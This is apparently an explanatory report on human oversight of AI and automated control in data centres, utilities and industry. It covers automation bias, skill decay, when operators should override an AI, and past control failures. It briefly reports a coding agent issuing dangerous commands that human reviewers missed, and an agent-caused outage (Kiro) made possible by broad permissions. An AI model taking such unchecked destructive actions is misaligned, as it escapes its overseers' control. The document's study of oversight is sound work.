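3. An operator who hasn't been controlling the plant lacks an up-to-date picture of it. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control in order to form one.
4. The operator usually has to take over because something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than a normal day does.

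People who supervise automation get the hardest cases and the least practice. A very reliable system may need more spending on training than an unreliable one, because the unreliable system's frequent alarms keep its staff in practice.

Asking the operator only to watch doesn't avoid the problem. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even motivated people can't watch an uneventful display effectively for more than about half an hour. Alarms can detect faults instead, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because they can write down numbers without taking them in.

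The argument combines three separate effects. An operator may not know what the plant is doing, may accept a wrong answer from the machine, or may no longer be able to do the job. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

### Losing track of the plant

Automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. Suppose a cooling coil slowly clogs. The controller opens the water valve a little further each day, and the air temperature stays on target. Nothing looks wrong until the valve is fully open and the controller can no longer keep the temperature from rising. Someone setting the valve by hand would probably have noticed days earlier.

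Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the loss of awareness in 1995. People in their experiment made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists. When the system failed, people with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide. People who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness, which suggests that passively following the system caused much of the loss.

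A later experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), had 30 people run a simulated control task with different divisions of labour. They did best in normal running when the computer carried out the actions, but they recovered better from a failure if they had been carrying out the actions themselves. Google's original arrangement, in which staff carried out the AI's cooling recommendations by hand, may therefore have made staff better able to recover from a failure.

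These were laboratory tasks, and researchers disagree about whether the results apply to experts in real control rooms. They call the general pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. More automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning tested this with expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant and found no such trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not properly tested the effect.

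Balfe's *Impact of Automation* also reports results that favour automation, from an experiment on railway signalling. Workload fell as automation increased, even during disruption, and performance was most consistent at the highest level of automation. But disruption is an easier test than a failure of the automation, because the automation is still working.

Automation can improve awareness by giving people time to think. Bainbridge describes a study in which pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply in abnormal flying conditions but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency. A data-centre technician who no longer has to adjust setpoints might use the time to look for clogged coils. Whether technicians do this depends on what other work their employer gives them.

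### Accepting the machine's answer

An operator can know the state of the plant and still defer to a machine that is wrong. This tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias. To measure it, researchers need to compare people who have the machine's help with people who don't.

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick used a simulated flight task to compare volunteers who had a computer aid with volunteers who didn't. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. Volunteers who had it missed events that it failed to point out, and they did worse at monitoring than those without it. They also followed its wrong advice when accurate instruments contradicted it. The volunteers weren't professional pilots, who might have been less likely to ignore the instruments.

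In Anthropic's test, paid reviewers missed most of a coding agent's dangerous commands. This looks like the same effect with modern AI, but the test doesn't show how much of the failure was due to trust in the machine. It had no comparison group that reviewed the same commands believing a human colleague had written them. Some reviewers may have been bored or not understood the commands, and might have missed the danger whoever wrote them.

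Doctors may also look less carefully when AI is helping them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which doctors examining the bowel moved their eyes less when AI was marking possible growths on the screen. This could mean that the doctors were searching more efficiently, or that they were leaving the unmarked parts of the picture to the AI.

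### Skill decay in pilots

Skill decay is the loss of an ability through lack of practice, and some abilities last much longer than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft.

The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly sound, although only two of them ever practised with neither the autopilot nor the display that shows a pilot which way to steer. Their worst result came in an aborted landing, when they missed 12 of 32 speed targets in one of the two manual set-ups.

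The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. All 16 had once trained thoroughly in navigating by radio beacon, but none still practised it without referring to the flight computer's route. When they had to navigate without that computer, only one finished without a significant error.

| Navigation task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Reach a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
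| Set the final course for landing | 4 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the right heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |
| Identify the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |

Casner and colleagues also disabled the automatic failure warnings and then introduced faults. When the altimeter went wrong, every pilot noticed a problem, but the five who didn't check the other altimeters all strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading became unreliable, 15 of the 16 pilots came close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning, and half of them set it off at least four times.

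Pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). This fits the idea that people keep their skills by following what the automation does. It could also mean that inattentive pilots do worse with or without automation.

The experiment's larger weakness as evidence of decay is that Casner and colleagues didn't test the same pilots earlier in their careers or compare them with pilots of less automated aircraft, so the size of any decline is unknown. They do cite a 1971 study that tested pilots before and after four months without flying and found the same split, with procedures fading faster than hand control.

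Data-centre work relies almost entirely on the kind of skill that faded. Technicians need to work out which sensor is wrong, remember the next step in a restart and predict how the plant will respond. Few need to hold a valve steady by hand, since simple controllers do that even when the AI is off.

### Skill decay in doctors

The best-known study of skill decay with modern AI comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI for detecting polyps. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, that share fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before the introduction to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after.

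The fall is probably not just chance, but something other than the AI may have caused it. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The second group of patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that the researchers' adjustment for age and sex didn't capture. In the examinations that used AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found before the centres introduced it. Either the patients had changed or the doctors had become less careful even when they used AI. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

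Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, and these doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without AI. If so, they still had the skill but weren't fully using it, which should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

A Norwegian trial supports this more hopeful reading. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and in 27.2% after they stopped. The Polish doctors, by contrast, were still using AI in other examinations when researchers tested them without it.

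The trial can't rule out a moderate loss, because its margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish one. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it, in which case they had little reason to lose skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

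Nobody seems to have published a comparable before-and-after test of data-centre or utility staff. An owner could run one cheaply by having technicians diagnose a set of simulated faults before the AI takes over the cooling, and a different set a year later.

### Staff who never learned

Tests of experienced workers can miss the slower loss of skill from one generation of workers to the next. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. A technician who joins after the AI takes over will not have learned those skills by doing the work manually.

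This takes years to appear. If a tenth of the staff leave each year and new recruits replace them, 43% of the people who once ran the plant without AI are still there after eight years. If a fifth leave each year, only 17% are. (The turnover rates are invented.) A manual drill in the first year would go well, but it would be a poor guide to how one would go in the eighth. Casner and colleagues similarly warn that their reassuring result on hand-flying may not hold if airlines cut the initial training it depended on.

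Junior engineers in cloud operations could lose their training in the same way. They learn by investigating ordinary incidents, which are the ones an operations agent is most likely to resolve. Their first real investigation would then be of an incident the agent had already failed to resolve.

AI can also help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of doctors who had trained with AI and doctors who had trained conventionally. The AI-trained group did better, but the study covered only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result. In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors found polyps in 39.5% of examinations while they had the AI, up from 31.9%. After the AI was removed, they showed no clear gain or loss, although three of the seven did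 no more than 25 examinations in that final phase.

A trainee endoscopist still steers the instrument and decides what to remove, so the AI's markings work as feedback on the trainee's own search. A technician who watches an AI run a chiller plant makes no decisions for the AI to correct. The two cases would be more alike if the technician had to choose a setting before seeing the AI's choice.

### Who gets the blame

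When a supervisor fails to catch a machine's mistake, the easiest explanation is human error. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called the supervisor's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident and protect the reputation of the technology and its maker, despite having had little control over what happened.

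One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the confused pilots stalled the aircraft. When Casner and colleagues gave 16 experienced pilots a similar failure in a simulator, nearly all of them came close to a stall. Blaming the pilots of flight 447 for not recovering doesn't explain much if most qualified people struggle with the same task.

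Sometimes the operator is at fault, so the idea shouldn't excuse everyone who works with a machine. In the Kiro outage that Amazon blamed on user error, the engineers had some control because they chose to let the agent make changes. But the company was also responsible for the permissions and the missing second approval. It is fair to blame a supervisor who had independent information, time to act and practice at running the system another way. If the supervisor lacked any of these, it was because of conditions the company chose.

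The crumple zone can also make it worth paying for reviewers who catch almost no errors. If customers and regulators accept that the reviewer was responsible, each error costs the company less. The company then has less reason to find out whether its reviewers can do the job.

### Training, manual practice and better displays

Bainbridge's first suggestion was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. She knew of an automated plant where the staff were so keen to do this that managers had to be present at night to stop them from switching the process to manual.

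Staff at a cooling plant could practise running it manually with little loss of energy savings. If the AI saved as much as it did in the Luo experiment, running without it for one day in 14 would lose savings equal to about 0.6–0.9% of the plant's energy use, provided that the staff did as well as the old rules. They would have to choose the settings themselves, because watching the old rules run the plant is just more supervision. They should also practise while the plant still has enough spare capacity to absorb mistakes.

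Rotation alone may not be enough to maintain unaided performance. Doctors in the Polish study alternated between days with and without AI and did nearly half of their examinations unaided, yet their detection in those examinations still fell. If the cause was lower motivation, they may have needed feedback on their results more than extra practice. Data centres should therefore score each manual day, for example on energy used and time outside the temperature limits, so that staff can compare it with earlier days.

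Simulators let operators practise dealing with faults that nobody would create on purpose in a live plant. Bainbridge says that a crude simulator is enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that fast reactions require a realistic one. Companies such as Meta already train their cooling controllers in simulators, and could presumably adapt these for staff.

Whether training helps depends on what people practise. In the Casner experiment, pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings in their regular airline training handled the faults no better than pilots who hadn't. The researchers suspect that the training covered a few familiar failures and didn't teach a general approach. Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and points out that it is odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for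 intelligence. Trainers can still choose faults that the trainee doesn't expect.

Better displays might help supervisors without taking the AI offline. In the Luo experiment, an operator who saw a chiller set to 8.3 °C against a limit of 7.2 °C could have overridden a correct decision, because those two numbers didn't show that the chiller's thermometer read high. A screen that included the correction for this error would have shown the operator that the setting was right.

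Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that making automation's activity visible helped operators when the automation controlled individual components. A further experiment, with automation that carried out whole procedures, did not show the same benefit. They advise caution about extending the principle to automation that behaves like an agent. Automation that adjusts a chiller's setpoint is close to the first case, while a cloud agent that works through a repair is closer to the second. It is still worth linking an agent's diagnosis to its evidence, but a company should test whether the links help its engineers catch more wrong diagnoses.

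## When a human override helps and when it does harm

Even an alert, well-trained operator can do damage by overriding an AI manager that was right. If the AI is usually right, most of the operator's disagreements with it are the operator's mistakes. But in the few cases where the AI is wrong, an override may prevent an error that would have overheated the building.

### A choice between two actions

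Suppose an AI and a human operator each decide whether to stop a chiller or leave it running. In this invented example, the AI is right 98% of the time, the operator is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Because there are only two options, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. In 1,000 decisions, the AI alone is right in 98 (0.98 × 0.10 × 1,000) and the operator alone is right in 18 (0.02 × 0.90 × 1,000). They therefore disagree in 116 decisions, or 11.6%, and the operator is right in about 16% of those.

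An operator who always insists prevents 18 AI errors and makes 98 wrongful overrides. That pays only if a missed AI error costs more than 98/18, or about 5.4, times as much as a wrongful override. The same threshold comes from dividing one set of odds by the other:

threshold = (AI's odds of being right) / (operator's odds of being right) = (98/2) / (90/10) = 49/9

If the AI improves to 99.8%, its odds rise to 499 and the threshold to about 55.

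In infrastructure, a missed AI error can cost far more than a wrongful override. Suppose that wrongly stopping a chiller causes $50,000 of damage from overheated servers, while running it unnecessarily wastes $100 of electricity. If the AI would stop the chiller, missing its error costs 500 times as much as wrongly overriding it, so the operator should keep the chiller running even though they will be wrong in about five out of six disagreements. If the AI would keep the chiller on, an operator who stops it risks $50,000 to save $100, which is a very bad bet at the same odds. A company could reasonably let staff keep equipment running on their own judgement but require a second opinion before they stop it against the AI's advice.

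The answer also changes if the operator knows something the AI doesn't. For example, a technician may have just closed a valve that the AI's data still show as open. Suppose that in such situations the AI is right 60% of the time and the technician 95%. The technician is then right in 93% of disagreements, and overriding is the better choice even if a wrongful override does 12 times as much harm as an AI error left uncorrected.

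The operator catches fewer of the AI's errors when both share a source of error. Suppose a faulty sensor leads both to the same wrong choice in 1% of decisions, while overall accuracy stays at 98% for the AI and 90% for the operator. In 1,000 decisions, the operator then catches only 9 of the AI's 20 errors.

| Situation, per 1,000 decisions | AI right, operator wrong | AI wrong, operator right | Both wrong | Minimum cost of a missed AI error for overriding to pay |
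|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 98 | 18 | 2 | 5.4 × a wrongful override |
| Shared faulty sensor | 89 | 9 | 11 | 9.8 × a wrongful override |
| Operator has extra information | 30 | 380 | 20 | 0.08 × a wrongful override |

With the faulty sensor, the AI and the operator agree on the wrong action about five times as often as before, and no override can help because nobody objects. Giving the operator a second thermometer would do more good than giving them more authority.

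Operators can do better than the table suggests if they can tell which disagreements to pursue and let the others go. Some AI errors are easy to recognise. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca) mentions unsupervised algorithms that priced a textbook at $23 million and thousands of other products at £0.01. The second mistake cost many small vendors up to £100,000. Almost any shop assistant would have rejected those prices, even one who was much worse than the algorithm at setting ordinary ones.

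### Experiments with people and AI together

In most experiments, people don't choose their disagreements well enough to beat the AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as an operator with an override does.

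People and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). But they did better than people working without AI, by 0.64 standard deviations. When the AI alone was better than the person alone, adding the person usually didn't help.

| Type of experiment | Combination compared with the better of the two alone (standard deviations) |
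|---|---|
| AI better alone | −0.54 |
| Person better alone | +0.46 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating content, such as text or images | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |

Two experiments with the same design illustrate the first two rows. The AI was right 73% of the time in both. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, while people identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If their errors and the AI's were independent, people who always chose correctly between their own answer and the AI's would have scored about 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds. The actual combined scores were about 19 points lower on the reviews and 5 points lower on the birds.

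Setting chillers routinely is probably like the hotel-review task, since the AI in the Luo experiment beat well-tuned rules. Database repair seems more like the bird task, because human administrators safely repaired far more cases than any automated method. A company could therefore have good reason to discourage overrides of routine chiller settings and rely on them in database repair.

These experiments don't show what to do about rare disasters, because a simple accuracy score counts every mistake equally, which sets the cost ratio at 1. At that ratio, the calculation above also predicts that a less accurate person who always insists will do harm. The participants included students and online workers as well as doctors, and the AI systems are now several years old.

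The participants also had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. A typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants had been right. Only ten studies included conditions with that feedback. Humans and AI together performed 0.12 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone when there was feedback and 0.17 worse when there was none, although neither figure was clearly different from zero.

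Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its answers. Explanations without feedback were associated with a loss of 0.31, and explanations with feedback with a gain of 0.30, though the gain could be due to chance. No study varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so other differences between the studies may explain the pattern. Still, the pattern gives companies a reason to tell engineers later whether an agent's diagnosis was right, in addition to linking the diagnosis to its evidence.

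### Overrides in a working business

Evidence from real companies is scarcer, and two of the best experiments point to opposite conclusions. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a retailer of car parts whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. Their overrides cut profitability by 5.77% overall but raised it for products whose sales were still growing. This fits the calculation, because a new product has little sales history and a merchant may know things about it that aren't in the data.

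*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a newer experiment at a spare-parts chain, in which merchants could change the sales forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm. Profitability was 4.92% higher on average than with automation alone. The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. Only 521 of the products were in the growth stage, so new products alone probably don't explain the gain.

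One plausible explanation is that the merchants corrected the algorithm's information and left the calculation to the algorithm, though this is a guess, since the experiments may differ in other ways too. A technician in a cooling plant could do the same by telling the AI that a thermometer reads 1.1 °C too high, instead of overriding the setpoint that looks wrong. If the technician is right, the correction improves every later decision, whereas the override fixes only one setpoint. But a mistaken correction would also spoil every later decision, so someone should check it.

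### Nobody sees what the rejected action would have done

Operators of infrastructure seldom find out whether an override was right. Suppose the AI proposes stopping a chiller, the operator leaves it running and the building stays cool. The building might have stayed cool anyway, but the operator can easily remember the override as preventing a disaster, because an unnecessary override only wastes some electricity that nobody traces to the decision. If the operator accepts the proposal and the building overheats, everyone knows. Experience can therefore teach operators to override too often. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much, has the opposite effect, and which is stronger probably varies from plant to plant.

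A company can learn more from a holdout period, during which it doesn't let overrides take effect. It could also settle each disagreement at random, carrying out the operator's choice half the time and the AI's the other half. With enough cases, the difference in results shows how much the overrides help or harm. A retailer can do this well because it has thousands of products and a mistake on one costs little. It is harder in a chiller plant, which is a single system that responds slowly, so one decision can affect the results of the next.

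Holdouts are also least useful for the most important errors. If an AI makes one serious error in 10,000 decisions, a plant with 288 decisions a day has one about every 35 days. Even if the operator objected to every one, only half would fall in the holdout, so it would take nearly four years to collect 20 there. The company would have knowingly let all 20 go ahead. Holdouts are better suited to low-stakes disagreements, such as those over small changes in water temperature.

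Simulation avoids the danger. POWER advises utilities to try out AI on a digital twin, a model of the system with no physical connection to the grid. After a disagreement, engineers could use the same kind of model to replay the afternoon with the rejected action. But the simulator may be wrong in the same way as the AI. If the AI learned to run the plant in that simulator, as Meta's cooling software did, a replay will tend to favour the AI's choice. The replay will also omit anything missing from the model, such as a clogged pipe.

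A company can also have a second AI model review each disagreement. This is cheap enough to do every time, but it gives only another estimate of what would have happened. Suppose the second model is also right 98% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would flag nearly all of the first model's 20 errors in 1,000 decisions, but if the models shared half of their errors, it would flag only about 10. Using a model from another company may reduce the overlap, and the Kiro team tries to do this by consulting models from three companies. A different model won't help if they all use data from the same faulty sensor.

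### Records of what the AI did

A replay or a review also requires a record of the original decision. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, quotes an expert who says that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". This is one person's judgement, not a count, but the requirement is demanding. An engineer would need the sensor readings the AI received, its proposal, the action that followed, the reason for any override and the exact version of the AI. The Luo controller changed every day, so replaying one of its decisions would require the networks it used that day.

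Operations agents make it harder to keep good records, because an agent may act through an account that has broad permissions or belongs to an engineer. A log that names only the account may not show whether the agent or an engineer gave a command. Geller (2026), in *Companies are failing to keep up with AI’s sprawl*, reports that three-quarters of organisations say they don't fully oversee the accounts of AI agents and tools. The figure isn't specific to utilities, but they are adopting agents too. *Deloitte*, T&D World's summary of the consultancy's April 2026 survey, reports that 38% of 60 investor-owned utilities were testing or using agentic AI.

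Utilities have begun to work on common standards. The research institute EPRI has started a project called SAFERai.power to produce templates for documenting the risks of AI systems and an open-source toolkit for assessing them. According to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*, its more than 25 founding members include Con Edison, which supplies New York City, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. These templates help a utility decide whether to deploy a system, but engineers would still need a log of the individual decision to judge an override.

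Regulators are still finding out which AI systems are in use. On 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days and disclose their policies for it. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) reports that the utilities must then file updates twice a year, and that officials call the effort one of the first of its kind in the United States. The order covers AI that only predicts or recommends as well as AI that makes decisions. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* quotes the regulators' concerns about risks including made-up answers, configuration errors and "functional brittleness".

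New York's inquiry into how utilities use AI, which *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) calls an audit, has only just begun, and the first reports aren't due until mid-November. The uses that utilities have described so far include inspecting equipment, predicting outages and serving customers, none of which requires letting AI operate the grid. A utility can still come to depend on such tools if it no longer has enough inspectors to do the work without them. The commission could check for this dependence by asking each utility how often its staff reject the AI's output and when they last did the job without it.

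In October 2026, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, asked the state's utility regulator to open a review. They want to know whether AI helps to manage electric, gas and water systems, according to *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use* (Keller, 2026). Tong is sure that the utilities use AI but says the extent isn't public, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). In their petition, they also asked how much human oversight each system has. A utility could answer that a person can override the AI at any time, but that answer would be more informative if the utility also reported how often anyone had done so and what happened next.

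## What automated industrial control has shown

Utilities may have little to report yet about overriding AI, but industry has decades of experience with simpler automation. Chemical plants, power grids and cloud services depend on it, and investigators have published detailed accounts of some of its worst failures. None of the failures below involved AI.

### From hand valves to computers

Operators of early chemical plants read gauges and turned valves by hand. By the 1930s, controllers powered by compressed air could hold a temperature or pressure at a target value, called a setpoint, so operators adjusted the setpoint instead of the valve. Electronic controllers followed, and in 1959 Texaco connected a computer to part of its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, to choose the setpoints. Luo and colleagues tested much the same arrangement in chiller plants, except that the computer program choosing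 the setpoints learned from data.

Each change moved people further from the valves. Bainbridge drew her warning about fading skills from plants like these. Old equipment often stayed in use beside the new, and Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says in its guidance that some purely pneumatic systems may still be running.

### A system that only shuts things down

Plants also acquired safety instrumented systems, which are separate from the controls that run the process and intervene when it becomes dangerous. Suppose a vessel of flammable liquid normally operates at 10 bar, and the main controller adjusts the heating to keep it there. The safety system has its own pressure sensor, logic and switch, and it cuts off the heating if its sensor reads more than 14 bar, whatever the main controller is doing. IEC 61511 is the international standard for designing and maintaining these systems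 in the process industries. After a trip, a person normally handles the restart, since HSE advises against automatic resets without a good justification.

The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), an industry group's guide, lists the standard's reasons for keeping the shutdown system separate from the main controller. The most important is that a fault in the controller should not also disable the shutdown. Companies also change their main controllers far more often than their shutdown systems, and separation lets them do so without proving again that the shutdown works. A small separate system is also easier to check, and harder to reach for an intruder who has broken into the main controller.

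HSE's figures help show the value of separation. A company may not claim that an ordinary control system fails less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The usual assumption is that an operator who has to respond to the failure will get it wrong one time in ten, or one in a hundred at best. Suppose the shutdown system fails one time in a hundred, and every controller failure causes an accident unless the operator or the shutdown system stops it.

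| Protection | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|
| Main controller alone | 11 years |
| Controller and operator | 114 years |
| Controller, operator and separate shutdown system | 11,400 years |
| The same, but 5% of controller failures also disable the shutdown system | 1,900 years |

A shared sensor could produce the 5% overlap. That overlap makes accidents six times as frequent, although the shutdown system still works in 94% of emergencies.

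A shutdown system may go years without being needed, so it can break without anyone noticing. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) therefore expects companies to test it periodically for hidden faults. If these faults occur *λ* times a year and staff test the system every *T* years, the average probability that it fails when needed is roughly *λT*/2. With one hidden fault every 50 years, annual testing gives a probability of 1 in 100, while testing every five years gives 1 in 20.

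Even in industrial control, the separation between control and safety systems has weakened. The 61508 Association reported in 2017 that plants increasingly connected both systems to one network, though few ran both in the same controller. It warned that one team might then build and maintain both, and could make the same mistake in each.

### Too many alarms at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, an explosion damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Flammable liquid had kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed the valve as open. The liquid overflowed into the pipes that led to the refinery's flare, and one of them broke.

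HSE's investigators found that the operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Engineers call this an alarm flood. If it takes five seconds to read and understand an alarm, one person would need about 23 minutes to get through them all, without acting on any. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the control-room screens also lacked an overview of the process, which might have shown that liquid was entering the vessel but not leaving.

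Besides the flood, HSE blames poor maintenance, a change to the plant that nobody had properly assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. An automatic trip on the overfull vessel might have ended those attempts earlier.

HSE now advises companies to show operators no more alarms than they can act on, or else to rank them. Software can hide minor alarms during a disturbance, as long as it shows them again when they matter. An AI system that ranks alarms does a similar job and might have helped at Milford Haven. But the operators would then have depended on a single program, and if it had stopped working, they might have taken the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

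### No alarms in Ohio

On 14 August 2003, an ordinary alarm program failed at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, and the operators could not tell the failure from a period with nothing to report. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) found that the control room received no new alarms after 14:14. The Register (2004) describes a "silent failure" of the alarm function, which the official investigation listed among the direct causes of the blackout that followed.

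The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* reports that three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut off between 15:05 and 15:42 that day. None was carrying more than its emergency rating, and the first was at only 44% of its rating. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

The operators also received phone calls about possible line failures and overloads from a nuclear plant, a neighbouring utility and two regional grid coordinators. When the neighbouring utility reported that a line had briefly shut off at 14:27, a FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report as wrong or irrelevant and did not look into why his own tools showed something different.

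FirstEnergy's computer staff had meanwhile restarted the main server, apparently without telling the control room. They finished at 15:08 but didn't know that the alarms had failed until an operator told them at 15:42, nearly an hour and a half after the last alarm. The blackout began shortly after 16:00 and hit an area with about 50 million people, according to the interim report, *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003). A test alarm every few minutes would have been a simple safeguard, because operators could have noticed when it stopped.

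More automation might also have limited the damage. Some other regions had equipment that automatically disconnected a few customers when the voltage fell too low, which can save the rest of the grid. Northern Ohio had little such equipment, and the operators who could have disconnected customers by hand did not understand the situation well enough to do it.

### Data centres leave the grid in Virginia

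The operators in Virginia had working alarms on 10 July 2024, but nobody had warned them how data centres would react to a fault. When a relay disconnects a faulty power line, other equipment usually reconnects it automatically in case the fault has cleared, as it often has after a lightning strike. That evening, a lightning arrestor, which protects the line from surges, had failed permanently. According to NERC's *Incident Review*, repeated reconnections from both ends of the line produced six faults in 82 seconds. The relays cleared each fault within 66 milliseconds, but each one cut the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal.

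Many data centres count such voltage dips and, typically after three in a minute, switch to backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all of it from data centres. The utility's own equipment disconnected none of it. Some sites did not need manual reconnection, because many battery systems return to the grid by themselves when the voltage recovers.

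The grid survived easily. Its frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and settled in about four minutes, and operators switched off equipment that was holding the voltage up. NERC was more worried about the future, because planners had long prepared to lose a large power station suddenly, but not to lose so many customers at once.

The relays and the data centres both did what their designers intended. A data centre running on its own generators is safe from its owner's point of view, but dozens of owners switching to generators at once can endanger the grid. NERC advised grid companies to allow for this when they decide how often a faulty line should reconnect.

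Two years later it happened again on a larger scale. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, reports that about 3,800 MW moved to backup power after a line fault in the area served by Dominion, Virginia's largest utility. That was more than a fifth of the area's demand and the largest such loss PJM, the regional grid operator, had experienced. According to Dominion's preliminary findings, most of the data centres switched during the first half-minute, which raised the voltage on the grid, and the high voltage then caused roughly another 1,000 MW to switch. The relays again worked as designed, and this time customers returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

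Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, told PJM's news service that "we feel they are disconnecting too early". NERC has drafted minimum requirements for how large computing sites ride through a dip, but Wharton expects them to enter a binding standard only in 2027. Until then, each owner can reasonably choose the setting that best protects its own servers.

### Two automatic processes collide at AWS

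In Virginia, the automatic systems that interacted badly belonged to different companies. AWS had a similar problem inside a single program in October 2025, and its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the problem in unusual detail.

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services rely on. Computers find it through the domain name system (DNS), which turns a name into the addresses of machines. AWS keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records for DynamoDB and changes them constantly, so it automates the updates. A program called the Planner writes successive plans, each listing the addresses to use. Another program, the Enactor, puts the plans into effect. Three copies of the Enactor run independently, so that updates continue if one fails.

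The outage needed an unlucky sequence of events. The plan numbers here are invented.

1. Enactor A checks that plan 100 is newer than the plan in force. It then runs into unusual delays.
2. The Planner keeps writing new plans, and Enactor B puts plan 150 into effect.
3. Enactor A finally reaches DynamoDB's main address and writes plan 100 over plan 150. Its check is out of date, but it does not check again.
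4. Enactor B cleans up old plans and deletes plan 100, which is now the one in use. This leaves the main address record empty.

The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair them by hand. Each step would have been sensible by itself, since deleting old plans is routine and the extra Enactors were there to make the system more reliable.

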